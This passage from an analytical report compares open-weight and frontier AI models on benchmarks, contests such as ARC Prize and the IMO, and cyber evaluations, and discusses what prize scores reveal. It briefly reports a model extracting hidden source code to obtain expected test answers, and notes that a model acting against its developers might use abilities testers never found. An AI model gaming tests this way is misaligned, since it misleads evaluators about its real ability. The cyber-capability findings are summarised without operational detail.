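| Coding benchmarks that Z.ai reported | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Cyber benchmarks, CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| All benchmarks, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Simulated attacks on whole networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 |

The second row comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* These lags are less exact than their decimals suggest, because "about the same level" is a loose match. But every row uses the same model and release date, so the differences come from the tests and how people ran them.

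Developers tend to report the tests on which their models do well. DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro level with models about two months old, while CAISI's put it eight months behind. CAISI has an interest too, since NIST, its parent agency, says its work should help advance American leadership in AI. But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its figure harder to dismiss.

Open-weight models also do relatively better on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. A likely reason is that open-weight developers tune their models harder to public tests, which Epoch AI gives as one reason its own estimate may be too low. But the private benchmarks may also measure different skills. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on CAISI's public collection of hacking challenges, so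 tuning to public tests can't be the whole explanation.

Contest problems are hidden too, but contest teams prepare specially for them, which no evaluator does on a model's behalf.

The last difference is elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. CAISI ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On problems from the Stanford Math Tournament, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% with the prompt, about the same as the best closed models. A 5–10% drop would have put it near or below GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap model that scored 92%. Leaving out this one-paragraph prompt could therefore change the apparent lag by months.

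CAISI also tested the closed models with their outer safeguards turned off, so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. Ordinary customers can't turn the safeguards off. The lag CAISI measures is therefore the time open-weight models take to match abilities that some customers of the closed models never had full access to.

### How much does a small machine add?

Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate has the hardware limit closest to a contest's compute cap, since it covers models that fit on one RTX 5090, an Nvidia gaming card that costs under $2,500. The best of these models matched frontier models from 6 to 12 months earlier on tests of science and general knowledge, a combined index, and a site where people vote on answers.

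Two months later, Epoch AI put the lag for open-weight models of any size at three months. If the two figures were directly comparable, requiring the model to fit on one card would add three to nine months to the lag. They come from different tests, so this is only a rough guide, but size clearly matters. Amazon Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, would fill more than 400 gigabytes even at three bits per weight, over four times the memory of an ARC Prize machine.

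The 2026 ARC-AGI-2 winners did better than the gaming-card estimate suggests, with Chen's entry at most five months behind. The contest machine has three times the memory of an RTX 5090, and the teams could choose from a year's worth of newer models and prepare for a single type of puzzle. Epoch AI warned that the lag in ordinary use may be longer than its estimate because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, a 
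warning that applies even more strongly to contest entries.

A gaming card's one advantage over the contest machine is that it has no time limit. A model can spend an hour on a problem if it needs to, while an ARC-AGI-2 entry has three minutes per task.

### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

The effect of compute is easier to see on the 2025 IMO, because people have tested several open-weight systems on the same six problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of them for 35 points, exactly the gold cutoff.

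The first open-weight model to reach gold on those problems appears to be DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in late November 2025, a little over four months after the laboratories' result. It has close to 700 billion parameters, and it reached gold by writing many proofs, checking them and revising the best. Nemotron-Cascade 2, with only 30 billion parameters, followed in March 2026, eight months after the laboratories.

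*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model of that size, SU-01, from May 2026. On the 2025 problems, it reached only the bronze standard when it answered directly. The extra checking, in which it criticised and rewrote its own proofs, raised its score to 35.

The lag at the gold standard therefore depends on the conditions:

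| Conditions | Months after July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Very large model, extensive checking and revision | 4 |
| 30 billion parameters, Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 8 |
| 30 billion parameters, SU-01 answering directly | No gold after 10 |

SU-01's training relied heavily on the larger models. Li and colleagues trained it on about 338,000 solutions, checks and revisions written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and used DeepSeekMath-V2 to judge its proofs during reinforcement learning. Like the AIMO 2 winners, they had to wait for a large open model whose output they could use for training.

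Gold scores on old problems also depend on who marks them. SU-01 would have missed gold if it had lost one more point. NVIDIA's 2026 system gives an idea of the likely marking error. Its own checker and a separate panel of models both estimated about 32 points, but the official graders gave it 30. The models had given credit for arguments on problems 3 and 6, for which the graders gave one point each.

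Those 30 points were still one above the gold cutoff. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, three versions of a 550-billion-parameter model wrote 384 proofs of each problem. Two of the versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments found it complete and correct. If none passed, the system used up to 16 of the best proofs and the judges' criticisms of them to produce 192 revised attempts. It could do this for up to eight rounds.

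After 1,464 of the run's 4,800 GPU-hours, the system had found all six of the proofs it submitted, and the remaining hours didn't improve the score. NVIDIA later let the search continue on problem 6. After 890 more GPU-hours, the system found a better attempt, which independent mathematicians gave four points out of seven. That would have raised the total to 33, unofficially.

Adding compute therefore improved results a lot when models had little of it, taking SU-01 from bronze to gold, and only slightly when they already had a lot. Contest entries have little compute, with only five processor-hours for a whole AIMO 3 run.

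NVIDIA's result also gives a longer lag, under stricter conditions. Its system worked on new problems within the contest's time limit, and official graders marked the proofs. By that standard, its gold came a year after the laboratories'. An open-weight system may have been able to meet that standard sooner, but the IMO takes place only once a year.

### Does the lag carry over to general work?

Measurements outside contests give roughly the same lag on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on the organisation's test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. That is at the upper end of the range for ARC-AGI-2, whose coloured-grid puzzles have little in common with furniture assembly.

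People also use these models for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work. It reports that Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. Heavy use shows that the models are good enough for many jobs at their price, but it can't show how far they trail on the hardest ones.

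The average lag can be badly wrong for an individual model. The table gives some of CAISI's results, as percentages, for GLM-5.2 and two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected users, while GPT-5.5 was on general sale.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Math Tournament | 97.8 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
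| Olympiad-style science | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Contest mathematics does not show whether GLM-5.2 trails the frontier, because all three models score close to 100% on it. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored about half as high as the closed models. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so developers can't tune their models to it.

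Unfamiliar and longer tasks seem to be harder for open-weight models even when marking is automatic. A common explanation for uneven results is that models improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train them by trial and error. That fits the mathematics scores but can't explain the PortBench results, since hidden test cases check those answers too. In cybersecurity, AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks than on short tasks, although it tested fewer long attacks and considers that result weaker.

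Even ARC puzzles are an imperfect guide to the same model's other abilities. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2 in CAISI's tests. Laboratory models had clearly passed that level by December 2025, about four and a half months earlier, so its lag on the puzzles was not much more than half the eight months CAISI measured overall. (CAISI averages ARC scores a little differently from ARC Prize, which might shift this by a few weeks.)

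For general work, the lag of the released models is a better measure than the lag of the contest entries built on them. Frieder's agents may solve grid puzzles better than the plain model, but that advantage wouldn't help anyone write a contract or run a laboratory.

### Can it predict how long society has to prepare?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a leading developer first demonstrating a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. Toner argues that governments should use this time to strengthen defences, since they are unlikely to stop the ability from spreading permanently. AISI makes a similar point about cyberattacks: defenders with access to the best closed models can act before open-weight models catch up.

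A contest lag would be a convenient estimate of this buffer because anyone can check the scores and dates. It is also close to the lags measured outside contests. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar lag in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

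Attackers may also resemble contest teams more than evaluators. AISI did no special tuning of the open-weight models, and says its results probably understate their abilities slightly. A criminal group with one purpose could spend months on software and training for it, as Frieder did for ARC. The lag measured without such work would then overstate how long defenders have.

The comparison is weaker because contest entries must run under a compute cap and attackers don't have to. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Attackers could easily afford to run models far too large for a contest machine, so they might gain an ability before any contest entry has it.

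A larger problem is that dangerous abilities can arrive suddenly. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. An average lag in months could not have predicted that it would reach one threshold while remaining far from the other.

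Two months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could build complete attacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which had announced the first model with that ability, Mythos Preview, about five months before. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but Epoch AI's tests support the main finding. Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 was level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, around March or April, when Mythos Preview appeared.

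This buffer was useful. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before a similar model became public. They could do this only because Anthropic told them about the model and gave them access. Diffusion is best measured from when a laboratory first had the ability, even in secret, but the buffer starts later, when defenders can respond.

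Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it on everyone's computers. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to them, though Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models help defenders too, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

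The same number of months can therefore be ample for a browser maker and far too short for a hospital. But even browser makers publish some security fixes before users receive the updates. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Months of warning help there only if the developers use them to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it.

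## Why do prize results bound frontier capability only from below?

A prize result sets a minimum for what AI can do on a test, because the winning entry is itself an AI system. It doesn't set a maximum, because stronger systems may have stayed out of the contest. The argument has four steps:

1. Contest-legal entries are a subset of all AI systems.
2. The best score in a whole set is at least as high as the best score in any part of it.
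3. A laboratory can download a published winner and run it, so the laboratory can get that score too.
4. The best achievable score on the test is therefore at least the prize score.

The true best score could be one point or sixty points above the best prize score, and the prize score would still be a lower bound. On the AIMO 2 problems, for instance, the best public score was 13 problems below o3-preview's until AIMO published the comparison.

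The third step depends on publication rules such as ARC Prize's, which let any lab run the winning programs, including on faster hardware.

### Where the argument can fail

AI systems can be compared fairly only if the tasks and scoring are the same for all of them. This condition is easy to break, as results from First Proof show. First Proof is a series of tests in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that the mathematicians have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that expert referees accepted at least one AI solution to seven of the ten problems in that batch. Four months later, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reported that another system, Ansatz, had passed all ten. But an AI model judged nine of those proofs, and the tenth pass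 was for a partial result. Ansatz may have solved more problems than the earlier systems, but the two scores don't measure the same thing.

The answers must also be secret and hard to guess. First Proof published the human solutions to the second batch on 10 June 2026, after which a system with internet access could have found them. Models can also extract answers from the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. A score obtained that way is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem. Guessing matters less in the prizes, because ARC-AGI-2 requires every cell of a grid to be right and AIMO 3 has 100,000 possible answers.

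Finally, the winner's score must not be mostly luck. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* counts 8,466 teams across the year's two contests. As a harsh test, suppose all those teams had entered the same ARC-AGI-2 program, and its scores had a standard deviation of two points, about what Nguyen and Trinh measured for one small model. The luckiest team would probably score between seven and eight points above the program's average. Subtracting that from Chen's 91.25% leaves about 84%. The real correction is surely smaller, because some teams' programs were better than others, but a cautious lower bound is still a few points below the winning score.

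### The best possible system and a particular model

"Frontier capability" can mean the best score any system could get on a test, or the score a particular general-purpose model gets on it. A prize result sets a minimum only for the best possible score. A laboratory that runs NVARC's program gets NVARC's score, but this doesn't show that the laboratory's own model can solve the puzzles.

In November 2025, NVARC's 24% was therefore a minimum for what AI as a whole could score, but not for GPT-5 Pro, which had scored 18.3%. Contest entries also outscored OpenAI's best model on ARC-AGI-3 when that model could rely only on its own notes. Treating the prize scores as minimums for these models would have overestimated them.

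Coding agents make the distinction less clear. An agent with internet access could get a high score by downloading and running a winning program, even if it couldn't solve any of the puzzles itself. A test of the model's own reasoning has to prevent this, but it doesn't matter to someone who just wants the puzzles solved.

### Why a laboratory's score is also a minimum

A test shows what a model did with certain instructions, tools and time. Other people may later get more from the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on capability because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. For example, on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of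 memory error. The paper attributes that low score to poor elicitation. It adds that scores on other benchmarks often rise steadily while the underlying model stays the same.

Elicitation can affect results more than the choice of model does. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a review of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by METR showing that on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version.

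First Proof is a recent example. In late April 2026, the contributors of its second batch of problems tried them on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. The models solved none of the ten. About a month later, First Proof ran four systems built on publicly available models, with up to 24 hours for the whole set, and between them they solved seven.

Part of that contrast arises because the organisers dropped a problem that a model had reduced to a known result. The later test also included ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, a stronger version that they couldn't use in April because it lacked the privacy terms they needed. It solved four or five problems by itself, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same model but let it consult Claude and Gemini when it got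 stuck, and solved six or seven. The ranges reflect disagreement over whether some solutions needed minor or major repairs. So even ChatGPT-5.5 Pro's own score was below what people could achieve by building on it.

The settings can matter as much as the harness. In ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 99.9% on the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games. The lowest score came from the low reasoning setting with the Standard harness, and was worse than the 35.2% Astra scored with reasoning turned off. Someone who tested only that setting would have had no reason to expect 99.9%.

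Explaining why a model fails doesn't make its score an upper limit on frontier capability either. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the ARC Prize Foundation's study of 160 game runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The analysis may well be right about those models under those conditions, but within months Astra scored 62.7%, even with the Standard harness.

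### The months before an announcement

Laboratories have their models for some time before the public does. A lag counted from a public announcement therefore starts too late. The contest side has a similar delay, because a team has its entry before the organisers publish the score. If both delays are in months:

true lag = measured lag + laboratory's delay − contest team's delay

The upper estimate of the lag, 7.4 months at 85% on ARC-AGI-2, includes about a month of contest delay, because submissions closed on 2 November. If OpenAI already had a model at that level two months before GPT-5.5's result in April, the true lag would be a little over eight months at most.

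The laboratory's delay has sometimes been much longer than two months. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* by the AI safety group Redwood Research reports that OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing pretraining, the longest stage of training, and kept o1 secret for ten months. The GPT-4 figure somewhat overstates the delay, since the model still needed further training. Redwood thinks the delay is now usually short because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them.

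AI companies have still kept some recent models internal for a while. OpenAI's gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO problems, announced that July, came from an unreleased model. Acharya and Delaney point out in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the company released GPT-5 the following month but planned to hold the olympiad model back for months longer. If that model was still unreleased when the open-weight DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold that November, a lag counted from its release date would be negative, even though OpenAI reached gold first.

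The first batch of First Proof problems gives a rare view of a model still in training. Mathematicians published ten problems in early February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted. They warned in *First Proof* (2026), their paper introducing the project, that the set was not yet a proper benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff ran an unfinished model on all ten. At first it solved problems 9 and 10. As training continued, it solved at least three more, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. OpenAI published its attempts on 14 February. It later withdrew its claim to a sixth solution and judged that at least five were probably correct.

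Public models did worse on the same problems. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and a version of Gemini solved two in the organisers' own trials, according to *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, whose author wrote problem 10. OpenAI's internal model was therefore probably well ahead of anything customers could use.

However, the comparison isn't clean, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising approach, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts on some problems. Anthropic (2026), a competitor, responded that the details of how OpenAI solved the problems matter a lot. The staff's help may have contributed to some of the five successes, though it is hard to say how much.

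AI may have been able to solve more than five of the problems that week. An outside team reported solving problem 10 and problem 3, which wasn't one of OpenAI's five. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos say in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* that both solutions were still being audited, and that the main lesson was that one prompt isn't enough.

By the start of June, ChatGPT-5.5 Pro had solved four or five problems from the second batch, whose proofs could be up to eight pages long instead of five. That suggests the public got this level of ability at most three and a half months after OpenAI had it. This estimate is rough because the problems were different and OpenAI faced fewer restrictions in February.

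The same thing happened in the summer, when OpenAI set an internal version of Astra to work on long-standing mathematical problems. It published ten solutions at least a month before ARC Prize published its test of the released model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the solutions include answers to two Erdős problems, from a famous list of open questions, and that each comes with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The ten solutions set a minimum for the model's capability, but they don't give a success rate because, as Willison (2026) notes, OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent money on without solving.

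### When is the minimum informative?

A prize score adds to what we know about the frontier only if it is higher than the best public score on the same test. Chen's winning score on ARC-AGI-2 was a great result for a small machine, but we already knew AI could do that well because GPT-6.2 had scored higher.

NVARC's 2025 result raised the known lower bound on what cheap, self-contained programs can do, but not on what AI in general can do, because Berman's harness had already scored higher with Grok 4.

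Prize results are usually most informative about cost and access. In the 2026 contest, an open-weight system scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2 without the internet, for about a tenth of what GPT-5.5 cost per puzzle. A company or government can treat that result as a minimum for what people can do with downloaded weights, regardless of what systems the laboratories have.

### What would be evidence of a maximum?

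Evidence of an upper limit on frontier capability would have to come from sealed tests of the laboratories' strongest models, including unreleased ones. Skilled people would have to work hard to elicit each system's best performance, with the same budget for each, and outside evaluators would need to see everything. Existing tests meet some of these conditions.

First Proof's third batch, in October 2026, used sealed problems and strict conditions. The organisers ran five systems themselves, for up to 24 hours each and without human help, and thirty experts graded the anonymised solutions (First Proof, 2026). A wrong answer could lose points, so leaving a problem blank could score better than attempting it. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, advises against pooling these results with the second batch's because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

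| System | Model | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with others | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra, run directly | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

ProofCouncil had the best score, but another system solved the one problem it missed, so the public systems together could do more than any single score showed. The other two systems were Siege, a harness from Anthropic, and MerLean, from an academic team.

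Humanize solved nothing despite spending about as much as ProofCouncil, so a smaller budget can't explain the result. This is stronger evidence of a limit on Kimi K3 than a low score under a compute cap would be. But only one team built a harness for the model, and a better harness might have solved something.

The reviewers considered the Kimi system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so at its release it was more than seven months behind on research mathematics, compared with 5.3 months on ARC-AGI-2. First Proof concludes that the open-weight gap in this field is substantially wider than Epoch AI's four-month average. The gap probably is wider, but with only ten problems and one open-weight entrant, it is very uncertain by how much.

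First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) limits the test to harnesses that use publicly available models, because the organisers want to inform mathematicians about tools they can get. The test therefore doesn't show how well unreleased models would have done, and the score of nine out of ten is another lower bound on frontier capability.

METR has come closer to seeing what laboratories hold back. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies could leave the project without anyone being told and could remove non-public information from the report. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, OpenAI also had to approve the published summary. A low score from such a test would be easier to trust if the company couldn't block its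 publication.

An evaluator such as METR could combine the two approaches by running unused contest problems on internal models, and should vary the harness and the budget. If the score keeps rising, the test hasn't found a limit. Astra's scores with the Standard harness, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, clearly showed this. If several independent teams stop making progress even with much larger budgets, a limit becomes plausible, but only for those models and the methods known at the time.

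Whether such a limit is good enough depends on its use. Misuse depends on what people can get a model to do, so a thorough search by skilled people is a reasonable guide. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* warns that such a search is not enough for a model acting on its own against its developers' wishes, because the model might use abilities that no tester had found.

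### Doesn't a low prize score still show that the task is hard?

A low winning score is only weak evidence that no AI system can do the task, because laboratories can't enter their best models without publishing the weights. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that some system can do it. If none can, the winning score will be low. If a laboratory's unentered model can, the winning score might still be low, say 80% of the time. A low score should then raise our confidence that no system can do the task from 50% to only 56%. If every laboratory had entered its best model, a low score might occur just 10% of the time when some system could do the task, and seeing one would raise our confidence to 91%.

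The evidence is stronger if people outside the contest have also tried with better models, as they had with ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported in December that the best Kaggle score had risen from 33% to 55.5%, slightly above the winner's 53.5%. Scores on a separate leaderboard were similar, although entrants there could use the laboratories' public models and about 1,000 times as much compute. At least seven well-funded startups had also started working on the problem. It was reasonable to conclude that these puzzles were hard for every publicly known method.

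But o3-preview's results later that month showed that the prize tasks were not hard for every existing system.

Problem 4 in First Proof's second batch, a metric geometry problem, is much better evidence of difficulty than a low score in a contest that excludes the strongest public models. None of the four systems made substantial progress on it, even though they had up to a day and could use those models. Yet Ansatz was reported to have passed ten problems by October, including this one. An AI model rather than a mathematician checked most of those proofs.
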